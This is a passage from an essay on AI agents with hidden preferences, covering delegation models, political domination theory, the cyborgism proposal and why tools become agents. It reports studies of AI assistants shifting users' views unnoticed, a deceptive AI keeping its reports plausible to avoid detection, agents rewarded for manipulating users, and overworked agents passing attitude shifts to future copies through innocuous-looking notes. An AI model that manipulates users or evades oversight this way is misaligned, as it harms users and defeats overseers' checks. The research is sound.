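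Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may not maximise expected utility and may have cyclic or context-dependent preferences. They argue that this only makes the problem harder, since even transparent and rational agents need near-perfect alignment. That seems plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove that the problem is harder with other kinds of agent.

Much weaker agreement can be enough for a limited set of tasks. In one of the paper's examples, though, a small average difference in preferences makes delegation harmful. Alice can open a closed box or leave it. The box holds a payoff of −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, so opening it yields 2 on average, and alone she always opens it. Bob can first look into another box, which tells him one value that Alice's box doesn't contain. If he shared her preferences, letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33. But Bob values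 opening the box either 4 points more than she does or 3 points less, with equal probability. This lowers her average to 1.92, so she should decide alone. Bob's average bias is only half a point, and a constant bias of that size wouldn't have changed any of his decisions, so the loss comes from the variation in his bias.

Besides knowledge and preferences, Herrmann and colleagues consider what they call reach, since an agent may have access to options that the user lacks. In another example, Alice can use three boxes and would earn 0.67 per box on average. Bob can use the same three and two better ones, and would earn 1.90. She would gain by delegating to him even if he kept 1 point each time. An agent that can read 300 papers in an afternoon gives the scientist a similar advantage. But an agent with more options also has more ways to do harm.

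### Goals that leave something out

The budget model assumes that the agent cares about the right quantity but is off by some amount. An agent may instead ignore something the user values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and an agent whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another.

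Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and adds up the four amounts. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designer tells the system to maximise only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the amounts start at 2, 4, 6 and 6, for a total of 18. If the system moves them to 5 each, the total rises to 20, the highest possible. But revenue plus engagement can still increase, so the system continues until these two are at 7.07 each and the others are at zero. The total is then 14.1, well below the original 18.

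The decline is limited here because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 covers cases with no such limit. Its two main conditions are that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Any objective that omits an attribute then eventually leads to an arbitrarily bad outcome, however well the designer chose the attributes it includes.

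This makes the word "immediate" in Kees and janus's condition precise. At 18 points, the same changes serve both the system's objective and the designer's, and the two diverge only after further optimisation. The system would look aligned in an early test, but it is unclear whether agreement that lasts only by luck is enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is for the agent to leave every attribute omitted from its objective unchanged. Any gain on the objective is then a real gain, but a designer who forgot an attribute can hardly tell the agent to protect it. The second is for the person to revise the objective regularly, so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at the moment. For the scientist, this would mean reviewing the criteria after each shortlist instead of using one set for the whole project. Regular revision works if the agent doesn't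 waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. If the agent might waste resources, the only safe course in the worst case is to switch it off at once. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places their paper among works that propose limiting how strongly a system optimises.

### Where the models fit badly

Averages can hide rare, very large losses. Suppose an agent has no bias in 99 tasks out of 100 and a bias of 3 in the other, on a scale that allows errors that large. Its expected loss is 0.01 × 3² = 0.09, the same as for the agents that are always off by 0.3. But a scientist who tries it on 50 tasks has about a 60% chance of seeing no error. If the rare error causes a battery fire, the low average does little to make up for the harm.

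A small error in an agent's preferences can also cause a disproportionately large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that correctly values a goal but also gives a means to that goal one-twentieth of the goal's value. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state, which it values less than the means. Its preferences therefore favor holding on to the means forever, so it never delivers what the user wanted.

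When a user has several goals, the agent can have a different bias b on each. If the scientist cares about charging speed, cost and safety, her loss might be a weighted sum of the squared biases. An agent that shares her preferences on speed and cost almost exactly could still be unacceptable because of a modest bias on safety. To judge this, she would need to know her weights, and Ellis and Huang's results suggest that she would find them hard to put into words.

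Agents also don't reliably have one stable bias, since updates and stored memories can both change what an agent favours. If these changes are random, they add to the variance and the formula still holds. But if the bias depends on the answer, subtracting the average bias can make the advice less accurate. For example, if an agent exaggerates only when laboratory results are unwelcome, its advice is correct the rest of the time, and the scientist would introduce an error by adjusting it.

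*Friend or Foe* (2025) replaces the constant bias with two possible types of AI, one that wants to help the user and one that wants to hurt her. Both know the truth, and the harmful one keeps its reports plausible to avoid detection. An average of the two types would describe neither, so the paper examines how restricting the AI's information and discretion can limit the damage if it is harmful. Nothing in the experiments on shopping or literature searches suggests an intention to hurt users, and the budget model is a better approximation of an agent with an ordinary bias.

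Even there, researchers can't yet use the 0.29 limit to sort real agents into good and bad ones. Song and colleagues' experiment with favoured websites, for example, counted how often agents chose the worse result. To convert that count into a loss, researchers would also need to know how much worse each result was for the user.

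## Harmless by coincidence and harmless by design

This year, with no cold chamber in her laboratory, the battery scientist wants a simulation as much as her agent does, and she is happy with the plan it drafts. This is the case that *Cyborgism* calls "not an immediate problem". One can still argue that something is wrong with her position:

1. The agent's preference influences her research.
2. The influence does her no harm, because it leads to choices she would endorse.
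3. She can neither check the preference nor correct its effects.
4. So whether it harms her depends on something outside her control.

The third premise is a matter of degree, since she could detect a strong preference with enough lists and patience. The conclusion is also only that she depends on something, and calling that bad requires a further reason. One possible reason is that the agreement may end. Another is that depending on someone else's goodwill is bad in itself, however long the goodwill lasts.

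Why the two agree affects whether they will still agree when her equipment changes. Imagine a second agent that finds out what equipment she has and proposes the best experiment she can run with it. This year both agents hand in the same plan. If a cold chamber arrives next year, only the second agent changes its proposal. The second agent agrees with her by design, because its choices follow hers, while the first agrees only by coincidence. She can't use their past plans to tell them apart, but she could give each agent a request that mentions a cold chamber and compare the results.

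### The kindly master

The idea that dependence is bad in itself comes from republicanism, a tradition of political thought that goes back to ancient Rome. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) describes its standard example, a slave whose kind master never interferes with him but could at any moment. Republicans say this slave is not free, because he acts as he likes only while his master allows it. He would be free if freedom meant only that nobody interferes with you.

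The philosopher Philip Pettit, who has done the most to develop this view, calls the master's position domination. In a 1996 definition that Hamilton quotes, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says interference includes removing an option, replacing it with another (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Removing an option can include setting the agenda, so making a shortlist could in principle interfere with a reader's choice.

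Pettit's example is an employer who can fire people for speaking about politics but lets them speak. The employees have two reasons for concern. The first is that the employer might use this power, which is more worrying the more likely it is. The second is that they are already subject to the power, and this reason remains even if the employer will almost certainly never use it. Pettit distinguishes this from the possibility that somebody will one day acquire such power, which is only a risk of domination.

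Pettit adds that people can live under domination without knowing it. Someone who learns years later that another person had this power over them was less free at the time than they thought. This seems to fit hidden preferences well, but he also requires the dominating party to know that it has the power.

His account also fits some choices better than others. Domination is clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, the choices that matter for a good life in a given society, such as managing one's own affairs, associating with others or moving house. Choosing a reading list for one battery project is a weak example of such a liberty. But Maas argues in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* that basic liberties increasingly depend on AI systems, and that even some seemingly innocent systems dominate citizens.

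### From masters to machines

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's account of freedom to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every area. Many researchers hope to make such an AI friendly, so that it looks after human interests, but Sparrow argues that this would give humanity the status of a well-kept pet. He thinks it still wouldn't be enough for the AI to ask people what they want and then do it. On Pettit's view, power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can effectively contest its decisions. If a superintelligence changed its mind, people couldn't overthrow it the way citizens can ultimately overthrow a government.

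The scientist is in a much better position because she can close the program and read the papers herself, which would take a few days or weeks. Sparrow's conclusion therefore doesn't apply to her, but his test does. She can contest a choice she sees, such as the order of the 15 papers, but not the exclusion of papers she has never heard of.

The scientist's case also lacks a familiar sign of domination. People under someone's power usually adapt to it, by flattering a master or avoiding a bad-tempered spouse. Hamilton finds the same behaviour online, where a man shopping for an engagement ring has to use a private browser window so that targeted ads don't spoil the surprise. The scientist doesn't adapt to her agent's preference because she doesn't know about it, which spares her anxiety but also keeps her from taking precautions.

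In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) objects that Sparrow's argument would also apply to a perfectly good God, who would have unlimited power over people and whom they could neither control nor remove. If domination is always bad, we should hope that no such God exists, and Luck thinks many people who value freedom would reject that. He also compares two futures in which humanity becomes corrupt and plans to attack every other civilisation. In the first, a friendly AI cannot act against human interests, so the attack goes ahead. In the second, the AI can act against them and stops the attack. Luck judges the second future better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it. He concludes that we should want as much freedom as possible while still allowing interference for the right reasons.

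This is a good reply to the claim that nobody should ever depend on a more powerful agent's goodwill. It also suggests a limit on agreement by design, because a scientist who unknowingly asked for a dangerous experiment would be better off with an agent that didn't simply follow her. But Luck defends only an agent that interferes for the right reasons, and he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be one. A user can't tell whether an agent with a hidden preference meets this condition, and an agent that favours simulations out of habit doesn't meet it.

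### Whether the dependence matters

Someone who cares only about outcomes may see no problem as long as the plans are good. But outcomes include future ones. As an illustration, suppose that the agreement has a 3% chance of ending each month and, once over, doesn't return by itself. The chance that it has ended by month k is 1 − 0.97ᵏ. If the scientist never notices, the number of months out of 24 in which she can expect to work with a harmful preference is:

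Σ (1 − 0.97ᵏ), for k from 1 to 24, ≈ 7.2

If she could detect and correct each failure by the end of the month it began in, she could expect only 24 × 0.03 = 0.72 such months. The plans are equally good until the first failure whether or not she can do this, so a good record doesn't show whether she can.

This argument works only if the agreement might end. If it were certain to last, a person who cares only about outcomes would have no complaint, but a republican still would. For a reading list, I would mainly emphasize the risk that the agreement ends.

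Companies also train agents to do what users want, so when training aims at a disposition, its agreement with users is by design. But nobody seems to have aimed at the liking for leisure questions that Wang and colleagues found, or at the preferences for certain websites that Song and colleagues measured. If a preference is a by-product of training, it agrees with a particular user only by luck.

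Sparrow considers the most extreme kind of training, which would make an AI unable even to want to act against humanity. He accepts that this might preserve human freedom, but doubts that anyone could train a superintelligence this way. He also warns that fixed motives become dangerous if the machine's idea of people's interests differs from their own. The warning applies to ordinary agents too, because the more firmly training fixes a preference, the less the agent will adjust when a user's aims change.

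Another objection is that people depend on the makers of all their tools. The scientist, for example, didn't build her thermometer. But she can test it in ice water, and it doesn't change after she buys it. *Machine learning and power relations* argues that people who rely on AI systems for their goals depend on those who develop and run them, and that the problem is the lack of ways to hold those developers and operators accountable. On this view, dependence is acceptable if someone is accountable for it.

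It also helps that the scientist can switch to another company's agent in minutes. Pettit discusses a rival theory by Niko Kolodny, who objects to social inferiority more than to power as such and considers unequal power less objectionable when people can easily escape it. But switching frees the scientist from a preference only if the new agent doesn't share it, and Żatuchin found that models from different companies share a preference for model-written text.

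Finally, Hamilton reports Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's argument that a system without intentions may be unable to dominate anyone. They think government by algorithm could even reduce domination, since algorithms have no will and their decisions aren't affected by hunger or pride. They attach conditions, though. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, customers must be able to challenge the decisions, and the algorithm must not simply pass on the will of its creators.

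Pettit defines an agent as a system that can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representation of them. The definition doesn't mention feelings, and even a team of lifeguards with ready-made plans for a few emergencies qualifies. An AI that pursued simulations throughout a workflow might qualify too, but to dominate the scientist it would also have to know that it could interfere with her choices. An AI that merely tends to pick simulations falls far short of these conditions.

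A dominating party is easier to find behind the agent. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that if an AI's constraints coerce its users, the main coercer is whoever set them. *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* similarly holds that the owners and managers of ride-hailing and delivery companies dominate workers through algorithms. The company that runs the scientist's agent knows it can change the agent's instructions overnight. If nothing stops it from doing so, it is in the position of the kindly master.

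By contrast, a preference that nobody at the company chose or knows about isn't domination on Pettit's account, because no party knowingly has the power. The argument from dependence still applies, since its conclusion isn't about anybody's will. A scientist who relies on a faulty instrument is also at risk, even if nobody has wronged her.

### When the agreement ends

The agreement can end because an update or a new persona changes what the agent favours. The work itself may also affect its preferences. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (2026) reports 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model played "Worker C" on a team of four and had to summarise a technical document to a strict rubric. In half the sessions, a manager soon accepted the work and gave clear feedback. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate work over five or six rounds, saying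 only that it didn't fully meet the rubric. The researchers also varied the pay, the manager's manner and whether poor workers might be shut down and replaced. Afterwards the models rated political statements from 1 to 7.

After the repetitive work, the models expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system they worked in. The shift was largest for the statement that society needs radical restructuring. On average it was only about 2% to 5% of the scale, but the ratings varied so little between sessions that for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 0.6 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an average session after repetitive work expressed less faith than about 73% of the sessions after light work. Claude also became more favourable to redistribution and labour unions, while the other two models did not. Pay and the manager's manner made no big difference.

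In a smaller follow-up, each agent wrote a short note for a future copy of itself. New agents read these notes and did only light work. On average, those given notes from the repetitive condition showed the shift too. The notes mostly described the working conditions and rarely mentioned politics, so a person checking them for political content would probably have approved them.

These are stated attitudes, and the experiment didn't test whether they change what an agent does. Some of the models' writing also showed awareness of being in a study, and a model that describes itself as an exploited worker may just be continuing a familiar kind of story. The result is still a reason for caution about a company's tests of a fresh agent, because the agent may express different attitudes after a long job, and its notes may carry them into the next job.

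An agent's preference can stop matching the user's goals when the task changes, even if the agent stays the same. In spring the scientist wants to screen a thousand possible electrolytes, and simulation is a quick and cheap way to do it. In autumn she needs to know whether the finished battery can catch fire after repeated charging in the cold, and she wants measurements. The agent's preference for simulation is now a danger, and her good experience with it may lead her to check less.

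Her own aims can also change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people's preferences change with age, circumstances and the passage of time. It also describes preferences as layered, from short-term wants through practical goals to commitments and values. People often plan to wait for a better result, then take the quicker one when the time comes. In January the scientist may decide to wait for laboratory data, but in June, with a deadline near, she may want a simulation. An agent that favours simulation matches her preference in June but not her January plan, which she might still endorse on reflection.

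### When the user is the one who moves

The user and the agent can also agree because the agent's preference has changed the user's. After a year of reading mostly simulation papers, the scientist may come to prefer simulations. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that after people make a choice, they often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. This happens most when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain, as they are at many choice points because the options are about equally good.

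In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with a GPT-3-based assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Independent judges found that the assistant affected the opinions people expressed in their posts. In a survey afterwards, the writers' own stated views had also shifted towards the assistant's side. GPT-3 is long out of date, and a survey straight after the task can't show whether the change lasted.

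A follow-up by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, involved 2,582 people in two experiments. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants noticed neither the bias nor its influence. Similar suggestions had less effect when presented as static text than when they appeared during writing. Warning people about the bias, before or after the task, did not reduce the effect. The researchers chose the bias in these experiments, and an ordinary agent's accidental bias might have a weaker effect.

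If agents move people in this way, agreement is poor evidence of alignment. Suppose half of all scientists prefer simulation and half prefer laboratory work, and that working with an agent for a year raises support for the approach it favours by ten percentage points. After that year, 60% of scientists will agree with the agent, whichever approach it favours. In either case, a company that measured only agreement would conclude that the agent suited its users better than it had a year earlier.

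*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows why this makes "aligned" hard to define. Most alignment methods assume that a person's preferences are fixed. Carroll and colleagues use a mathematical model in which preferences can change over time, partly because of what the AI does. They find that methods that ignore such changes may reward an AI for influencing people in ways those people don't really want.

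Suppose the scientist would now give the best laboratory plan 7 points out of 10 and the best simulation plan 4, but would give the simulation plan 9 if her agent first persuaded her that simulation is better. Training on the ratings she gives afterwards rewards the agent for persuading her, because it gets 9 rather than 7. If training uses her present standards instead, the simulation plan still gets 4, so the agent does better by leaving her views alone and proposing the laboratory plan. But it then has no reason to show her sound evidence for simulation, even if she would later be glad to have seen it.

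Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences. Each either tended to permit undesirable influence or was too risk-averse. Defining alignment as making choices the user would endorse if she understood them has the same problem, because it doesn't specify whether her earlier or later standards count.

Kanwal and Tran propose judging a change in a person's values by its whole course. The values should develop coherently and on the basis of evidence, the person should endorse the change on reflection, and there should be limits on manipulation. They point out that schools and public health campaigns also shape preferences on purpose, so influence alone can't be the objection. These criteria seem reasonable but are hard to apply, because someone whose standards have already changed can't impartially judge whether the change was good.

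### Correction and loyalty

The scientist depends less on coincidence if she can correct the agent herself. She could write down her criteria before she sees any list, so that she has a record of her standards from before the agent influenced them. She could also use one version of the model for a whole project, and have a program show her ten of the 45 rejected papers, chosen at random.

This sample would expose a strong preference. Suppose half of the 60 good papers are simulations, and so are all 15 on the shortlist. Then 30 of the 45 rejected papers report laboratory work, and she can expect six or seven of them in her sample. If the agent's preference is only 100 Elo points, the sample has about 5.4 laboratory papers on average, compared with 5 for a neutral agent. She couldn't detect that difference, but she could still swap in any rejected paper she liked better.

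Other protection has to come from the companies that control agents. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, propose that US law should impose a duty of loyalty on those who develop and deploy them. Lawyers already owe their clients such a duty. It would fall on the companies because software is not a legal person and has no assets to pay damages. Existing law probably wouldn't create the duty by itself, so the brief calls for new legislation, starting with regulated fields such as health care and finance. The duty would apply only to tasks that the user had delegated, and it would include at least four obligations:

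- **Disclosure:** companies reveal commercial relationships, such as referral fees, that could influence the agent's decisions.
- **No self-serving steering:** their agents don't direct users to the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
- **Limited use of data:** companies use what the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
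- **Consent:** the agent asks before it takes certain high-stakes actions.

Genasci Smith and colleagues don't think disclosure is enough, because users may never see the options that an agent rejected. The co-writing experiments support this view, since warnings didn't help there either. The researchers also expect private lawsuits to achieve little, because users can't see most breaches and each person loses only a small amount. They therefore want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. A bill by Senator Mark Warner, still a discussion draft in August 2026, would prohibit agents from benefiting their providers at the user's expense.

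The proposal covers commercial conflicts of interest much better than accidental preferences. A travel agent that books a partner hotel and conceals a cheaper, better one would breach the duty. But an agent that favours simulations earns its company nothing by doing so, and a list of referral fees wouldn't reveal the preference. The bias that Betley and colleagues found in Claude's advice about job offers from Anthropic falls between these cases, because it favours the company but involves neither a product nor a commercial partner.

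A law that covers accidental preferences would also have to require companies to look for them and to correct or report what they find. That requirement is closer to a duty of care than to a duty of loyalty. Pettit compares laws against domination to antibodies, which make people immune even if they don't know they have them. A duty to test could likewise protect the scientist from a preference she never discovers, if the company's tests find it.

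## The proposal to use AI that has no preferences of its own

A duty on companies to test their agents would still leave people working with agents that have preferences. *Cyborgism* proposes to work with base models instead, on the following argument:

1. A base model predicts how a text will continue and doesn't direct it towards any end.
2. Training a base model to be an assistant makes it more goal-directed.
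3. When a person selects among a base model's continuations, the selection is the only step at which anyone's ends affect the text.
4. So a person who thinks with a base model in this way is the only one directing the thinking.

Kees and janus reject two more obvious remedies, an AI that only carries out orders and an AI that only answers questions. To do either job well, an AI has to pursue a task, keep track of it and stay in touch with the facts, as an agent must. They say a question-answering AI looks a lot like an agent in a box with a limited channel to the outside world. Building one would therefore bring dangerous agents closer, even if that AI were safe.

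### The model as a law of physics

The first premise comes from *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay by janus. Scott Alexander recounts on his blog Astral Codex Ten that AI safety writers of the 2010s had argued over three designs for a future AI: agents with a built-in goal, "genies" that follow orders, and "oracles" that answer questions. In the essay, janus argued that language models like GPT are none of these.

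The essay compares such a model to a law of physics. A physical law determines how a situation changes from one moment to the next, and it has no goals even when it applies to people who do. A base model similarly determines how a text continues, with each new token changing the situation. janus calls the model the simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. The smuggler who wanted to reach the coast was a simulacrum, and her determination was not a property of the model.

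### Choosing among continuations

Loom is a program that janus built for working with base models. It stores text as a tree. A user writes an opening, generates several continuations and reads them side by side. The user then prunes the poor ones and continues from a good one, or returns to any earlier point and starts a new branch. janus generated from a few to more than 100 continuations at a time, and usually branched again within a paragraph. They steered the text mostly by selecting continuations and wrote very little by hand. Their largest tree had about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch had about 300.

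Suppose the battery scientist starts a document with a description of her problem and the words "The next experiment will be", and has a model continue it. Suppose also that 70% of the model's continuations propose a simulation and 30% a laboratory test. If she wants a laboratory test and generates eight continuations, she has about a 94% chance of getting at least one, because the chance that all eight propose simulations is 0.7⁸, or 5.8%.

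Selection has a much larger effect when she repeats it. If the model wrote a ten-step plan by itself, it would propose laboratory work at every step about six times in a million (0.3¹⁰). If she picks from eight continuations at each step, she can get such a plan about 55% of the time (0.942¹⁰). This assumes that the model's probabilities stay at 70% and 30%. In practice they would probably shift in her favour, since the model continues the pattern of the text so far.

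But she can only choose from the continuations the model generates. An idea that appears in 1% of continuations has about an 8% chance of being among her eight, and she would need about 230 for a 90% chance of seeing it. A shortlist limits a free choice in the same way, although here the omission serves no goal of the model's.

Information theory gives a rough measure of her contribution. Picking one of eight continuations supplies at most three bits, since log₂ 8 = 3. If a paragraph has 100 tokens and the model's uncertainty averages two bits per token, singling out one paragraph from all those the model might have written takes about 200 bits. The other 197 or so come from random sampling, weighted by the model's probabilities. Most of those bits concern wording that she doesn't care about. Still, reading twice as many continuations adds at most one bit to her share.

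janus's own account fits this picture. They write that they could constrain any feature of a text but only so many at once, and that they seemed to get far more out of the system than they put in. The idea for Loom took shape partly in this way. In one story, a character mentioned a "Loom Space", and when janus steered another character to ask about it, one of the branches produced an operating manual for a tool of that kind. janus had selected for some revelation about the problem they were thinking about, but hadn't anticipated a manual.

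### A predictor is not neutral

Kees and janus support the first premise by arguing that a base model learns to predict text that already exists, so training doesn't reward it for making a less accurate prediction to bring about a particular ending. They accept that the model may do some computation for later tokens in advance, but don't count this as steering. The reasoning is sound for an ideal predictor, but a real network only approximates one, and its errors need not be random.

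The simulated characters are a harder problem. A commenter on the essay asked what to make of simulacra that "manifestly do pursue goals", and janus describes characters who kept working out how their world was being simulated. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen worries that a system without goals might still contain processes that plan. He writes that this seemed mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after training only on prediction.

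For the scientist, this means that if a document reads like the notebook of a researcher devoted to simulation, the model will continue it that way. The imagined researcher may find reasons to dismiss laboratory work for page after page, just as an agent with a coordinating preference would. The scientist can remove him by changing a paragraph or going back to an earlier branch, and the model will not try to bring him back. But she has to notice him first, and he may have entered the text without her asking for him.

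The model's predictions can be biased even when it isn't playing a character with goals. Kees and janus had argued that alignment researchers, unlike companies, needn't worry about models that produce controversial content. A commenter objected that a model that writes "Men are doctors; women are nurses" outside any role has a flawed picture of the world, and that a person using it to think should care about this. The number 42 in Burtch's Kaggle programs is a harmless example of the same kind of bias, since an accurate predictor of programmers' code would write it too.

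The first premise is therefore plausible if it means that the model has no overall goal for the text. But a model without such a goal can still favour some kinds of content. For a given opening, a base model can favour simulation as consistently as the agents in earlier examples did, and this kind of tendency makes a shortlist one-sided.

The second premise has some support. Kees and janus point out that ChatGPT plays one limited character, with a clear bias towards answering in the same sort of way each time, while the base model can play many characters. Ferraz and colleagues found more ambiguous evidence when they compared Qwen2.5 before and after assistant training. The two versions differed internally but made almost identical choices, so a person who saw only the choices would have gained little by switching to the base model. That experiment used simple games. Wang and colleagues measured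 preferences among tasks but had no base models to test. It is therefore still unclear how much of an assistant's taste in tasks or papers comes from assistant training.

Newer base models raise a further doubt, because their training text presumably includes a great deal that AI assistants wrote. A model that predicts such text well will reproduce some of the assistants' tendencies.

### Who directs the combined system

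One commenter, apparently David Scott Krueger, thought the most fundamental objection was that nobody can yet tell whether someone who merges with an AI in this way is still in charge. Kees, whose forum profile uses the name Nicholas Kees Dupuis, replied that answering this question seemed critical because the whole point was to find systems in which the human remains fully in control.

Other commenters described what might go wrong. One said that if a person becomes a cyborg without understanding what they are doing, the person might be in control, the machine part might be, or the truth might be somewhere in between. Another thought the combination was more likely to develop goals that neither part had than to end in a power struggle. A third wrote that "The human is doing the steering" captures something important but isn't always true, because some of the direction comes from the model.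 This commenter still shared the hope that the approach could strengthen human agency for at least a decade.

The measure of influence used for agents can make the question of control more precise. Here, it is the change in how often the scientist ends up with a simulation when her model, which proposes simulation 70% of the time, is replaced with one that proposes it 30% of the time. If she takes a laboratory test whenever one of the eight continuations offers it, she ends up with a simulation 5.8% of the time with the first model and almost never with the second, so the model's influence is about six percentage points. If she has no preference and picks a continuation at random, she ends up with a simulation 70% of the time with the first model and 30% with the second, so the influence is 40 points.

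So how much control she has depends on how clearly she knows what she wants, as well as on the tool. This is awkward for the proposal, because janus used GPT mainly to explore the boundaries of their own thinking, and people who are exploring usually don't yet know quite what they want. The third premise is weakest then, because when someone picks whatever seems interesting, their choices still reflect much of the model's distribution.

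The model may also change what she wants. A user called Flipnash described a state with no barrier between one's thoughts and the text, much as a player stops feeling the controller in a video game. janus had experienced this too and had designed interfaces to encourage it. janus found that seeing several continuations at once was somewhat protective, because it showed how arbitrary each one was. This is an advantage over a single fluent answer, but eight continuations that all assume a simulation would make that assumption look less arbitrary. The co-writing experiments also suggest that people can absorb a slant without noticing it.

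Kees and janus acknowledge part of the difficulty. They see a significant risk that people will build systems with a human in the loop where the human isn't the source of agency. One reason is that the intuitions about agency behind the proposal "are not formalized or well understood", and they list formalising these intuitions as a research task.

### Usefulness and speed

They also concede that usefulness and agency are hard to separate. Making Wikipedia more accurate makes it more useful without making it more of an agent, but many other improvements increase both usefulness and agency. In their example, an engineer can improve a missile's shape and the way people aim it, but can't predict the wind perfectly. A computer that corrects the course in flight solves this problem by making the missile slightly goal-directed.

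The battery scientist would face the same temptation. After a month of picking continuations in Loom, she has a record of thousands of choices, each showing which of eight texts she preferred. A program trained on this record could choose for her and save hours of reading. Kees and janus warn about this kind of automation, yet janus's list of improvements to their workflow includes collecting human feedback and training on it. Companies also make assistants by training on comparisons between texts, so a cyborg's data could turn the base model into the kind of system it was meant to replace.

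Several commenters made a different objection, based on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process can gain when only part of it gets faster. If a model can take over a share p of the work, and does that share instantly, the greatest possible speed-up is:

S = 1 / (1 − p)

Delegating half the work can at most double a person's speed, because they still have to do the other half. One commenter would have been very surprised if cyborgism raised research rates by even 50%. Loom can also add to the person's share of the work, because someone has to read all the continuations.

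Amdahl's law applies to a fixed set of tasks. Kees and janus agree that speeding up existing work would "only buy us so much", and hope instead for kinds of thinking that people couldn't do before. They admit they have little evidence for this beyond anecdote. janus reports that GPT-3 hadn't been massively helpful for alignment research directly, and that its main benefit was a better understanding of language models. Another commenter pointed out that the law also limits the damage, because a cyborg with bad aims can't work much faster than its human part allows.

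A factor of two may be worth accepting for an individual scientist. She could let an agent convert files and check references, and use a base model only for choices that affect the direction of her work. But it is hard to tell which choices those are, and a competitor who delegates everything may get ahead of her.

### What became of the approach

The proposal attracted a small research community. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (ukc10014, 2023), an introduction to the topic, reports that participants in that year's AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, two training programmes for alignment researchers, were working on it. Kees and Sofia Vanhanen published another tool, the Pantheon Interface, in July 2024. The forum LessWrong still collects posts under the tag *Cyborgism*, whose description is only a stub. One of these posts cautions against putting language models into human thinking.

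Access to Loom was one practical obstacle. Users learned in the comments on the essay that the open-source version was old and hard to use, and that newer versions were proprietary or not public. People who wanted to try the method also needed a base model, whereas anybody could open ChatGPT.

Kees Dupuis has since moved on to conversations between people. He describes himself as a cofounder, with Vanhanen, of Mosaic Labs, where they are developing Nexus, a discussion platform meant to help groups reason better. He writes that he wants to use ideas from digital democracy to build tools for group dialogues in which AI acts as a facilitator. This work still aims to support human thought, but a facilitator has to make choices of its own, such as whose point to bring up next.

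Meanwhile, agents have spread in the way the essay's proposal was meant to avoid, even into AI research. Most people who think with AI use assistants, so the proposal has had no real test at scale.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* offers an explanation for this. It responds to Holden Karnofsky's argument that advanced AI could remain a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but has no goal that would give it a reason to trick the driver. The essay argues that such tools will lose out to agents, for an economic reason and a technical one.

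The economic reason is that people want results more than advice, and that keeping a human in the loop adds delay. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading system's decisions, speeding up the rest can never make the system more than twice as fast, a limit no high-frequency trading firm can accept. Gwern concedes that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the economic pressure to persist.

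Judging by Gwern's history of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help, the game is uncomfortably similar to Loom. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players let the computer suggest several moves and picked one, which won many games. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong move. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

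The comparison is weaker for choices between acceptable options. The rules of chess define winning, so once a program picks better moves than the human, nothing is lost when the human leaves. If two experiments are equally good except that the scientist cares more about one, no program can be better than her at caring about it, and it could at most learn what she cares about. But a company that counts finished experiments wouldn't notice if her preferences were lost, and might remove her because she is slow.

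Agents have a technical advantage over tools because taking actions helps a system learn and reason. A system that can decide which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run will make better use of its resources than one that can't. Gwern also gives a simple proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always refrain from acting and behave like a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also covers only performance, and an agent that matches a tool's answers may still have preferences that the tool doesn't.

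*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion by considering what a tool might recommend. Suppose a user asks a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources she has. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most effective, so the best plan may be to let it act as an agent. On this argument, a user could give up control by following good advice, though she could also rule out such plans in her request.

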